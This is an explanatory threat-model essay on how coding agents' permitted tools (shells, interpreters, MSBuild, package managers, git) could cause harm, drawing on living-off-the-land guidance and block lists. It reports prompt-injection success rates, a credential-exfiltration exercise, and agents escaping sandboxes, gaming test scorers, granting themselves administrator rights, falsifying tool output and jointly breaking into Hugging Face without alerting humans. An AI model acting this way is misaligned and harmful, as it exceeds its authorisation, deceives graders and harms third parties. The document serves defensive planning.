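# Harm through permitted developer tools: a threat model for coding agents

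## Why a coding agent's ordinary tools are a security problem

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to do software work. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor's agent mode, Aider and Devin are examples. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists what these agents do unaided: run commands, install packages, edit files, run tests, use the network and push branches (upload changes to a shared copy of the code). Many developers also switch on auto-accept, so the agent works with the developer's own permissions and very little oversight.

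A coding agent uses the programs already on a programmer's machine: interpreters, which run code in languages such as Python; compilers, which turn source code into executable programs; package managers, which download and install other people's code; and git, which records the versions of a project. Attackers have long used the same programs because security controls allow them to run. Defenders can remove or block these programs on most office computers, where nobody writes software, but a coding agent can't do its work without them.

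### Fixing a failing test

The model only produces text. As OpenAI notes in an account of its agent tooling, it can propose a shell command, but another program has to run it. That program is the harness, which passes the model's requests to tools, applies the permission rules and sends the results back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. The most general tool is the shell, which reads a line of text and starts whichever programs the line names.

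Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. A test is a short program that runs part of the project's code and checks the result. In the first turn, the agent runs npm test in the shell and sees three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file. In the third turn, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The agent then reports the fix in a closing message.

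That account names only one outside program, npm, but running it starts others. npm is a package manager for JavaScript, and here it looks up the test command in the project's configuration and runs it. That command typically starts a test framework inside Node.js, which executes JavaScript. Since auth.ts contains TypeScript, something must first translate it into JavaScript. Node.js then executes the project's code, including the lines the model just wrote. No harness can skip this step, because a test must execute the code to give a result.

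Other failures require other programs. If a library is missing, the agent needs the package manager again to download and install it. If the test passed last week, the agent can use git to find which change broke it. In Go, Rust or C, the agent has to compile the project and then run the executable it has just built. Each of these programs is a permitted tool, one that the agent may run because its work requires it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the terminal.

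A harness can avoid some interpreter calls by supplying its own editing tools. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 recorded runs on programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits through a built-in editing tool under a generic harness and 92.4% under Claude Code. Under the generic harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its edits with short Python scripts written directly in the command. An organisation can therefore reduce interpreter calls through its choice of harness and model, but it still has to let the agent run the tests.

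Other counts show the same pattern. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), inline Python appears in 88.2% of the runs and a test suite in only 33.2%, so agents evidently use the interpreter for much more than testing. Of the 153,496 "action" commands in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), 21.2% are Python and 11.6% are git. Agents in *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) used over 720 distinct Linux commands, including package managers and compilers, though the tasks were designed to go beyond ordinary coding. All these runs come from benchmarks or training collections, so the shares in a company's own repositories could be quite different, though it would be surprising if agents there didn't use the interpreter.

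### Lists and sandboxes

The obvious way to restrict these tools is with lists. An allowlist names commands, programs or network domains that the agent may use without asking, and a denylist names those that the harness always blocks. The command gate checks each command against these lists before the command runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

In the research harness from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), for example, the shell is the only tool for working with the code. The harness's default allowlist contains commands that display files and git history. By default, it refuses forced recursive deletion, commands run as administrator and uploads through git, among others. Neither group includes an interpreter, compiler or test runner, although the tool description recommends the shell for running tests and builds.

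*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such items a graylist, meaning that nobody has yet established them as benign or malicious. One way to handle them is to ask the user each time. A graylist assumes that more information will eventually let someone move each item to the whitelist or the blacklist. More information can't settle the question for an interpreter such as Python, which is itself benign but will do whatever the next script contains.

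A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, on the files and network that a process can reach. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox that Claude Code uses on macOS and Linux lets commands read files and write inside the project folder, but gives them no network access by default.

OpenAI's *Local shell* tells developers to always sandbox commands or filter them with strict allowlists and denylists. The lists check a command before it runs, while a sandbox restricts the running process, whatever the command looked like. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

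### Living off the land and application control

Living off the land means attacking a system with legitimate tools already present on it instead of bringing in malware. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explains why this works in *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land* (2024), issued jointly with the NSA, the FBI and others, including agencies in four allied countries. The tools are already installed and trusted, so their use blends into normal activity. Attackers don't have to write custom malware, and defenders have few of the usual signs to search for, such as a known malicious file. Chinese and Russian state-sponsored groups have used the approach against critical infrastructure. CISA calls it a misconception that administrative tools are safe to allow everywhere because they are legitimate. Its own test teams often find such tools open to every user.

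Application control is an operating-system policy that allows only approved programs to run, and CISA recommends it as a defence against living off the land. Antivirus software, by contrast, allows any program it doesn't recognise as bad. The effectiveness of application control depends on how the policy identifies programs. Sedgewick and colleagues write that a filename is too weak to use alone, since an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. They prefer the publisher's digital signature combined with a cryptographic hash, a value computed from the file's contents.

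But even perfect identification establishes only which program is running, not what instructions it receives. Control over scripts is crude, because blocking a class of them generally means blocking the program that interprets them. That is fine on a kiosk that runs only a web browser, one of the guide's examples. Software development is nearly the opposite case, because developers need interpreters and every changed build produces a new executable whose hash is on no list.

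### Advice that assumes nobody is developing software

The conflict is easiest to see in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Technique T1127, MITRE's *Trusted Developer Utilities Proxy Execution* (2017), last revised in May 2026, covers utilities for development, debugging and reverse engineering that can execute code. Many of them have legitimate signatures. In proxy execution, an attacker gets such a utility to run malicious code. The code then runs through a trusted process, and application control does not stop it because it has approved the utility. The entry also covers Smart App Control, a Windows feature that checks unsigned programs against a cloud list of safe ones. Attackers may get past it by exploiting the good reputation of a signed application. Older material lists T1127 under Defense Evasion, but MITRE split that category in April, and the technique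 is now under Stealth and Execution (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

MITRE recommends that organisations remove developer utilities they do not use, block or restrict those they do not require, and consider disabling the installation or execution of software from the internet through such utilities. This is good advice for an accounts department, and easy to follow. For a coding agent, the first two measures apply only to tools the project does not need. If a project needs no C compiler, somebody should remove the compiler from the machine, but a Python project still needs Python, which can run any code. The third measure is more useful, because an agent can often work offline once someone has installed the project's dependencies.

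The detection strategy depends on the setting in the same way. It looks for a trusted developer utility that runs "in a non-developer context" and then does something suspicious, such as starting a command shell, loading an unsigned library, writing and running a new executable, or immediately connecting to the network. A coding agent always works in a developer context, so the first condition never holds. The suspicious actions are little help by themselves, because build tools start shells, compile-and-test cycles write and run new executables, and package managers connect to the network. Dropping the context condition and keeping the rest would probably produce constant alerts.

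T1127 also covers only Windows, while many agents run on other systems, as Anthropic's macOS and Linux sandboxes show. CISA and its partner agencies report living off the land on all three systems. Incident responders see it mostly on Windows, which the agencies attribute to how widely organisations use Windows. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces a related ATT&CK technique in which attackers may also abuse trusted programs on Linux to run malicious commands. T1127's reasoning is therefore still useful for agents on Macs or Linux servers, but its detection strategy and material on Smart App Control apply only to Windows.

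A defender can learn very little from a program's name once an agent has a legitimate need for that program. An agent can use npm both to run a project's tests and to install a stranger's package. Application control treats a Python process that checks a login function and one that copies the developer's credentials as the same approved program. To distinguish use from misuse, a defender might instead examine the full text of the command, the source of the instruction behind it, the files and network that the process can reach, and what the process does once it is running.

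## Deciding whose harmful intent to plan for

Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude divides the sources of harm into external attackers, user misuse and model misbehaviour. A coding agent can run the same harmful command and do the same damage in all three cases, but the cases differ in how much the adversary controls, what it knows about the machine, and whether any defence can detect the problem before the command runs.

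Anthropic puts defences in three places: the environment the agent runs in, the model itself, and the outside content that the model reads. Only limits on the environment work regardless of intent. If credentials are kept out of a sandbox, they can't be taken from it by a thief, a careless employee or an over-persistent model. Defences in the model and filters on content have to detect signs that something is wrong, and some adversaries leave far more signs than others. So the limits on the environment should cover all three adversaries, but detection needs a separate plan for each.

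### Outsiders and the text an agent reads

An outside attacker may control only some text that the agent will read. Prompt injection means placing text in that material, or in the agent's instructions, to make the agent serve someone else's purpose. It works because tool output and the user's request are in the same prompt, and the model has to distinguish instructions from data. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a code-hosting site, that can pass its malware checks and still load a README (a project's introductory file) containing hostile instructions. Pinning versions, verifying signatures and reading the source help against malicious code, but they don't detect text aimed at the model.

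Outsiders can also attack the software around the model by conventional means, or get their own code onto the machine in a package, as in the Nx compromise described in the section on package managers. They usually can't see the machine in advance, but this probably hinders them little, because anyone can install the same coding agent and practice attacking it, and developers tend to keep their credentials in the same few places.

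Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and could revise the text in response to failures, the rate was 5–6%. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would give about a 9.5% chance of at least one success, or anywhere from 5% to 14% allowing for rounding in the 0.1%. A low rate on one attempt offers little protection when the attacker can easily try again. Someone who plants text in a popular repository may get thousands of attempts at once, though without the chance to adapt. If 10,000 agents read the text and the benchmark rate held, about ten would comply.

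Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that attacks on Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest success rate so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures for coding from Anthropic's system card. Adaptive attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The 5–6% for Opus 4.7 comes from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable.

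The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat, citing an earlier system card, reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A team that lets its coding agent operate a desktop or browser can't rely on the result from the coding environment.

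Of the three adversaries, the outsider leaves the most evidence for a detector, because the injected text contains a request that the user didn't make. Detection should happen before the text reaches the model, because afterwards the log may show only a successful, authorised request. In Anthropic's coding products, a small, fast model can inspect a tool's output before the harness adds it to the prompt. Hostile text that gets into a memory file or a project's standing instructions is also loaded again every time the agent starts.

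### Users, including deceived ones

A user controls the prompt, the approvals and often the harness settings, and knows the project and its credentials better than any outsider. Anthropic counts both malice and carelessness as misuse. For example, a user might ask the agent to bypass an annoying check or to run a destructive command that the user doesn't understand. An honest user can also pass on a stranger's instructions, as happened in an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026.

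A researcher playing the attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email, along the lines of "can you run this for me?", with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one of the setup steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee launched it. Across 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

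The model's defences had nothing to detect because they work by comparing actions with the user's intent. An instruction in a hostile README to send credentials conflicts with a user's request to fix a test, for example. Here the instruction was part of the request, so the action matched what the user had apparently asked for. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. That seems a little generous, since some contractors would have asked why the setup involved sending credentials to an unknown address, though plenty wouldn't have.

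The 96% isn't comparable with the 0.1% for Opus 4.7, because the benchmark averages over many attacks, most of which fail, while the exercise repeated a single well-made one. The exercise also didn't measure how many employees would fall for such an email. It does show that once a user has pasted in a malicious prompt, the model can be a very weak safeguard. Anthropic's view is that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through an egress control that blocks the upload whatever the reason for it and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach.

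After the exercise, someone shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The prompt could now reach an agent without an employee pasting it in. The team added a canary string, a unique marker, to the thread so that it would notice if anything picked the prompt up.

Limits on the agent alone do little against malicious insiders, who could run the same commands from a terminal, but they do much more against deceived or careless users, who mostly wouldn't have typed those commands themselves.

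### Models that work around restrictions

In the third case, nobody has asked for harm. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search git history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. The git example is the hardest for a defender to handle because reading a project's history is normal work, and in most companies an agent that finds an earlier solution there has saved time.

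While investigating the Hugging Face break-in described below, OpenAI found similar cases in its training records, including three in tasks that did not call for hacking. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time, found no setting for that, and gave itself administrator rights to change the time. A third needed linked files to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access, so it attacked the internal service that supplied software packages to try to reach the internet through it.

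The examples from both companies show that such behaviour happens, but not how often it would happen in a customer's repository. According to The Decoder, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. AI developers also test for some of this behaviour directly. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers sandbox escapes and the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries.

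Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

The model controls more than either of the other adversaries. It chooses each command, receives the error message when a restriction blocks one, and writes the explanation that the user reads. It can draw on what it has read in the project and what it learned about the tools in training. A filter on incoming text can't help, because the model can cause harm without receiving any hostile text. Comparing the action with the user's request helps only if the request makes clear what is off limits. A defender can still examine the action and, where the harness exposes it, the model's written reasoning.

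### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security test that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and supposedly no contact with the other agents. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Within a week, agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

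Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and agreed that OpenAI could redact non-public information. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. They expect some errors remain. OpenAI published its own technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as their investigation.

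About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The evidence for the agents' motives is their written reasoning. Many had tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. An AI classified 100 agents that joined at the peak, and it labeled this as the primary motive for around 60% and a search for solutions or other agents' runs as the primary motive for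 roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and note that the two motives often overlapped.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. But it also describes agents that already had the correct answer and kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the answer, so the break-in didn't improve any agent's score.

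Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and a few declined to take part. One agent vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering, but the attack continued. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and took production credentials and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator or host-level access across several clusters (groups of connected servers). Agents later also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

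People had earlier chances to stop this. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI has a monitor that reads models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

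Ordinary development tools played a documented part in the incident. The test environment could give agents a shell, Python and a way to install packages. The packages came through Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted internally so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public package registries. Agents created the first message board in May without using a software flaw, by leaving notes for one another with the shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. Reaching the internet through Artifactory did require flaws, including previously unknown ones. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators show that an interpreter or a package manager would have been enough to reach it without those flaws.

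A company that uses a coding agent to fix tests is in a very different position from the one in this incident, where the assignment was to hack something, many tasks were impossible, some agents ran for days, and the safeguards were off. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more under a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model). That is reassuring, but the reduction may not hold outside that test, and the spreadsheet agent attacked the same package service while working on an office task. Of the incident's conditions, blocked tasks are probably the most likely to recur in an ordinary company, because missing files and failed downloads are common in software development. OpenAI now intends to reward models for reporting that a task is broken,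 or for stopping safely.

### How an agent differs from a human intruder

A coding agent starts with access that a human intruder would first have to gain, so defenders don't get the early warning that a stolen login can provide. This was only partly true of the agents in the July incident. They began with legitimate access to OpenAI's package service, but they entered Hugging Face with credentials they had found exposed on the internet, much as human attackers do.

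After one agent posted a working method, hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined. OpenAI concludes that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that human attention limits its pace. Nobody timed a human team against the same systems, so the claim that the agents were faster than people is an inference, though a plausible one.

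The agents also divided the work. Some looked for credentials, others developed exploits or coordinated the rest, and they shared Python and JavaScript files. A company's single coding agent has no other agents to share the work with, but it has broad knowledge of tools, as the range of commands in *LiteCoder-Terminal* suggests. If a defender blocks one program, the agent may well know another that does the same job. It is less certain that the agent will use that knowledge to get around the block. That probably depends on the model, its instructions and how badly the task is stuck.

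Unlike human intruders, these agents mostly didn't try to avoid being noticed by people. Their reasoning often dealt with automated checks blocking their next step, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to evade human observers. That makes a transcript more useful to a defender, provided it is accurate. The investigators found falsified tool output in at least 96 transcripts, all of it in small and obvious tests. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different logs. Some agents also edited or deleted log files inside their own sandboxes, but the authoritative record was elsewhere, and the investigators found no case of an agent changing it after the fact.

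## What the record shows about compilers, build tools and interpreters

Security teams dealt with misused developer tools long before coding agents existed. Since at least 2019, Microsoft has published a list of legitimate programs it advises customers to block, and American, Canadian and Australian agencies give similar advice. Most of this advice exempts machines that need the program. That exemption covers every tool a coding agent's project requires, so the most useful part of this record concerns tools that must remain available.

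### Approving a program also approves its input

An interpreter runs whatever code it is given, so a policy that allows Python allows every Python script. AppLocker, the older of two application control features in Windows, controls whether a program may start but not what it does afterwards, according to Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker*. Some interpreters check AppLocker's rules before running a script, but others don't, so AppLocker can't control every kind of interpreted code.

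The newer feature, Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC), can also enforce rules on scripts. Microsoft's *Essential Eight application control* lists PowerShell, VBScript and a few other Microsoft technologies under script enforcement, but not Python or Node.js. Administrators approve a script by its hash or its publisher's signature. That suits a company with a few dozen maintenance scripts, but not a coding agent that writes new scripts all day.

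A build tool turns a project into finished software by following the steps in a project file. MSBuild, Microsoft's build tool, uses an XML project file. Since version 4 of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, this file can also contain source code, which MSBuild compiles and runs during the build. The feature's legitimate purpose is to let teams add build steps that MSBuild lacks, but it also makes the project file a program, even though it looks like configuration. Whoever edits the file decides what MSBuild does, and coding agents edit project files as part of their normal work.

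With a compiler, the danger comes mostly from running the executable it produces. Application control can handle this better than it handles a script, because the executable is a new file that the policy can block. Blocking it is right on an office computer but would stop work on a developer's machine. WDAC therefore has an option that lets developers run and test unsigned code, as *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition* (paulberg, 2025) explains on a Microsoft blog.

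Some tools also compile and run code without leaving an ordinary executable for the policy to check. Microsoft warns that .NET's features for loading outside libraries or generating code at run time can get around application control, and it offers a setting to harden them.

### How attackers have used MSBuild

MITRE gives MSBuild its own entry, T1127.001, under the technique for developer utilities. It created the entry in March 2020 and last revised it in May 2026. Microsoft signs MSBuild, so a policy that allows MSBuild will also allow the code in the project file.

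MITRE's entry on MSBuild names five examples. The attack framework Empire has built-in modules that abuse MSBuild and similar utilities. In a campaign called Frankenstein, attackers used MSBuild to execute a file they had made. The espionage group MirrorFace used MSBuild in Operation AkaiRyū to compile and run a tool called FaceXInjector. Attackers can also use MSBuild to start the malware NOOPLDR. One version of the PlugX malware loads from inside a .NET project, which MITRE says is "presumably to bypass application control techniques".

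CISA's *Disable or Restrict Microsoft Build Engine (MSBuild.exe) (CM0130)* (2025) reports that attackers have used MSBuild to install remote access malware, programs that steal credentials, and beacons from the attack tool Cobalt Strike.

None of this shows how common the abuse is. The security company Bitdefender analysed 700,000 security incidents and found living off the land in 84% of major attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025). That figure covers legitimate tools of every kind, and the article promotes a Bitdefender product for the problem. SecurityBrief Asia, reporting on the same research, lists Microsoft's C# compiler among the tools that attackers often use. It also reports that monitoring focused on administrators' tools is less likely to recognise MSBuild, which is used mainly by developers.

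Even if the 84% figure were reliable, a defender couldn't use it to judge how suspicious a particular build is. A development team may run MSBuild hundreds of times a day, and nearly all of those runs will be harmless even if attackers use it often.

### Microsoft's block list

Many Windows policies start by approving everything that Microsoft has signed, which includes MSBuild. Microsoft's block list then excludes certain programs. A forum copy of *Microsoft recommended block rules* from May 2019 has 22 names, while the May 2022 version in BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) has 41, so at least 19 were added in three years. Microsoft compiles the list with help from outside security researchers, and it contains only programs that somebody has already found and reported. A company that fully applied the 2019 version could still have allowed programs that Microsoft later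 advised it to block.

The 2022 version includes MSBuild, the general .NET command, bash and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. A coding agent on a Windows machine could easily need all four. The 2019 wording allows for this, because it recommends blocking the programs "unless your use scenarios explicitly require them". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2019), in an alert also titled *Microsoft recommended block rules*, likewise told administrators to test and apply the rules for unused programs.

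The advice has stayed much the same. In March 2025, paulberg recommended blocking PowerShell, MSBuild and Windows Script Host unless the business absolutely needs them. The same post mentions BGInfo, a small utility whose latest version fixes a vulnerability in older ones. An update can't fix MSBuild in the same way without removing something developers use, because MSBuild is designed to run the steps in a project file.

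Published block lists can contain mistakes. Varonis' *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) reports an incorrect version limit in a block list that Microsoft published for AppLocker. The error could allow a program to run that should have been blocked, and correcting the number fixes the problem. Anyone who copies a published policy should test that it blocks the programs it names.

### How Australia adopted the list

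The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, tells organisations to apply Microsoft's list to stop attackers from misusing Microsoft programs that most policies approve by default. The instruction is control ISM-1544 in the agency's security manual and part of the Essential Eight, ASD's set of basic defences.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control* requires the list on workstations and internet-facing servers from level two, the minimum for the government bodies the policy covers. It requires the list on other servers only at level three. At level two, the rule could therefore cover a coding agent on a developer's laptop but not the same agent on an internal build server, where it can do just as much with MSBuild.

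Formal adoption doesn't guarantee compliance. According to IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight*, 22% of Australian federal entities reached level two overall in 2025, down from 25% in 2023. ASD attributes the shortfall to tougher requirements introduced in November 2023. The 22% figure covers all eight defences, so some of the other 78% may well have applied the block list.

*Information security manual September 2026 changes* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) adds several controls for AI agents and lists no change to ISM-1544. Under the new controls, organisations should give an agent only the tools, functions and permissions that its purpose requires, and keep a register of the tools, permissions and data that each agent can access. A team whose agent builds .NET software now has to reconcile these controls with ISM-1544, because the agent's minimum set of tools includes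 a program on the block list. Microsoft's exception for required programs presumably covers this, but the team would be wise to record the exception and the limits that replace the block.

The framework around the list is also changing. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) opened a consultation in June on a replacement, the Essentials series, and promised strong alignment with existing controls. ASD expects to retire the Essential Eight in about two years, and the new series may include a chapter on AI agents, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*.

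### Why the 2024 guidance still recommends allowlists

The February 2024 guidance from CISA, the NSA and their partners covers administrators' tools as well as developers' tools. It draws partly on real intrusions and on tests by red teams, who attack a network with the owner's permission. In one intrusion, attackers had long-term access to an organisation and compromised its domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins. They lived off the land throughout, using tools already on the organisation's systems. CISA's red teams showed that an attacker could take over an entire Windows domain with little or no investment in tools, and defenders rarely detected the teams.

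The guidance gives PsExec, a Microsoft utility that runs commands on other computers, as one example of a bad "allow" policy. Administrators use it regularly, so organisations grant it very broad exceptions, which attackers exploit to move between machines. The program's hash and signature are the same whoever runs it, so a permission that one group needed for one job ends up applying to everyone. Suppliers of detection software may also assume that such tools are safe, or administrators may ask for settings that allow them because they worry that their own work will be blocked.

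The agencies therefore want administrators to decide who may use each tool and for what, and to limit permissions accordingly. They still recommend application allowlisting, even though the tools attackers prefer are already on the list. Their main reason is that an allowlist designed around job roles restricts activity to a narrow path that is easier to monitor. It also makes it harder for an intruder to bring in more tools. The agencies don't expect allowlisting to work alone, and they say that nothing fully prevents or detects living off the land.

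Much of the guidance's hardening advice concerns what an intruder can reach:

- Uninstall software that a machine doesn't require.
- Block outbound internet access by default on back-end servers. Where a server needs access, allow specific destinations, because anyone can rent space from a large cloud provider, including attackers.
- Divide the network so that one compromised machine doesn't expose the others.
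- Keep attackers from reading defensive settings, since they can adjust their methods to what they find.

The agencies also ask software makers to limit or remove dynamic code execution, which lets a program run code supplied after it has started. That is reasonable for an accounting package, but the makers of Python can't do it because running supplied code is Python's purpose.

### LOLBAS and GTFOBins

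CISA refers defenders to public catalogues of programs that attackers can misuse. LOLBAS covers Windows programs, scripts and libraries. GTFOBins covers Unix programs, and LOOBins covers macOS ones.

LOLBAS classifies a program's possible misuse by function. Its entry for *Msbuild.exe*, for example, includes executing code and bypassing an application allowlist. For each function, the entry gives the use case, required privileges, affected Windows versions and matching ATT&CK number. A separate field lists ways to detect the misuse. GTFOBins also organises its entries by function, including starting a shell and reading or writing files.

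These fields help a defender choose a control. For example, the MSBuild entry lists ordinary user privileges as all that is required, so removing administrator rights won't prevent this use. If a program can write files, the defender has to decide where it may write. If it can download or upload, the defender needs an egress control, which limits the outside destinations a process may contact.

A defender can sensibly start with the agent's own machine, or the container image (a packaged set of files and programs) in which it runs. General-purpose images often include programs that nobody on the project chose. The defender can list what is installed, look up each program, remove what the project doesn't use and set limits for the rest. A Python project may need a C compiler only to install certain packages, in which case the defender can install them first and then give the agent an image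 without the compiler.

The catalogues can't include a project's own scripts or an executable that the agent has just compiled, so a program missing from them may still be unsafe. A program that is listed isn't necessarily malicious or defective. Copying a whole catalogue into a denylist would break many projects and still miss everything the catalogue doesn't cover.

### A tool inventory for a coding agent

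The inventory below groups tools by what they can do as designed. A real inventory would name the programs and versions on a particular machine. "Run code" means the tool can execute instructions from a file or other input that the agent can change.

| Tool class | Run code | Write files | Reach the network | Start other programs | Does the agent need it? | Control that could bound it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
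| Shells, such as bash and PowerShell | Yes | Yes | Yes, directly or through other programs | Yes | Nearly always | Sandbox covering everything the shell starts |
| Interpreters, such as Python and Node.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the project uses the language | Sandbox, egress control, no credentials within reach |
| Build tools, such as MSBuild and Make | Yes | Yes | Often, to fetch dependencies | Yes | If the project uses them | Sandbox, offline builds, review of changed project files |
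| Compilers | Usually not, though some languages run code during compilation | Yes | Rarely | Often, such as a linker | For compiled languages and some packages | Removal where possible, limits on where they write, same sandbox for the output |
| Test runners | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tests do | Yes | Nearly always | Sandbox, test data instead of production data |
| Package managers | Yes, often during installation | Yes | Yes | Yes | When dependencies change | Egress control that allows only an approved package source, or installation before the agent starts |
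| Git | Yes, through hooks and some settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually for history, less often for uploads | Protected hooks and settings, narrow credentials, egress control |
| Remote administration tools, such as PsExec | Yes, on other machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Removal |

Most cells in the four capability columns are marked "yes", so separate rules for each tool would achieve little. If a rule stops Python from reaching the network, the shell or the test runner may still be able to reach it. A limit has to cover every process the agent starts and all of that process's descendants.

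The rows differ more in whether the agent needs the tool, which depends on the project and sometimes on the stage of the work. Withholding tools the agent doesn't need is also the easiest way for an organisation to reduce its risk. For example, an agent that fixes tests has no obvious need for a program that runs commands on other people's computers.

### Which lessons carry over from office computers

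MITRE warns that attackers can use MSBuild to get malicious code past application control. A developer's machine often has no policy that would stop a new Python script, so an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to go through a build tool. The Windows record is good evidence of what these tools can do but weak evidence of how attackers will use coding agents, since most attacks may use simpler methods.

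Removing unused tools is still worthwhile, but it helps less than it would on an office computer. A single remaining interpreter can do much of what the removed programs did, and a coding agent can probably write a working replacement for a missing file-transfer tool. An interpreter can't provide elevated privileges or account access, so the best candidates for removal are programs that run with those privileges or hold a login, along with any credentials they have stored.

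An allowlist of programs has a similar weakness, since it can block a ready-made attack tool but not a script that does the same job. On Linux, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests fapolicyd, which can approve programs by location, hash or file type, or because the system's package manager installed them. A policy that approves only what the package manager installed would normally allow Python but block a program the agent had just compiled. This could suit an agent that works only in Python, but it would prevent an agent that works in Rust from running what it had built.

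Advice to block a tool outright doesn't apply where the project needs it. CISA acknowledges this in its 2025 page on MSBuild, calling it "detrimental" to disable the program where an organisation uses Visual Studio or builds .NET code from source. It recommends monitoring MSBuild instead and restricting it by user and role, so that only people who need it for their jobs can run it.

That works well for separating developers from accountants, but it doesn't separate a developer from an agent running under the developer's account, because the agent inherits the role. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's September controls, each agent should have its own identity, and any tool it invokes should have only the permissions allowed by both the user's access rights and the agent's authorisation for the task. A developer could then be allowed to publish a release while the agent fixing the tests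 was not, even if both used the same build tool.

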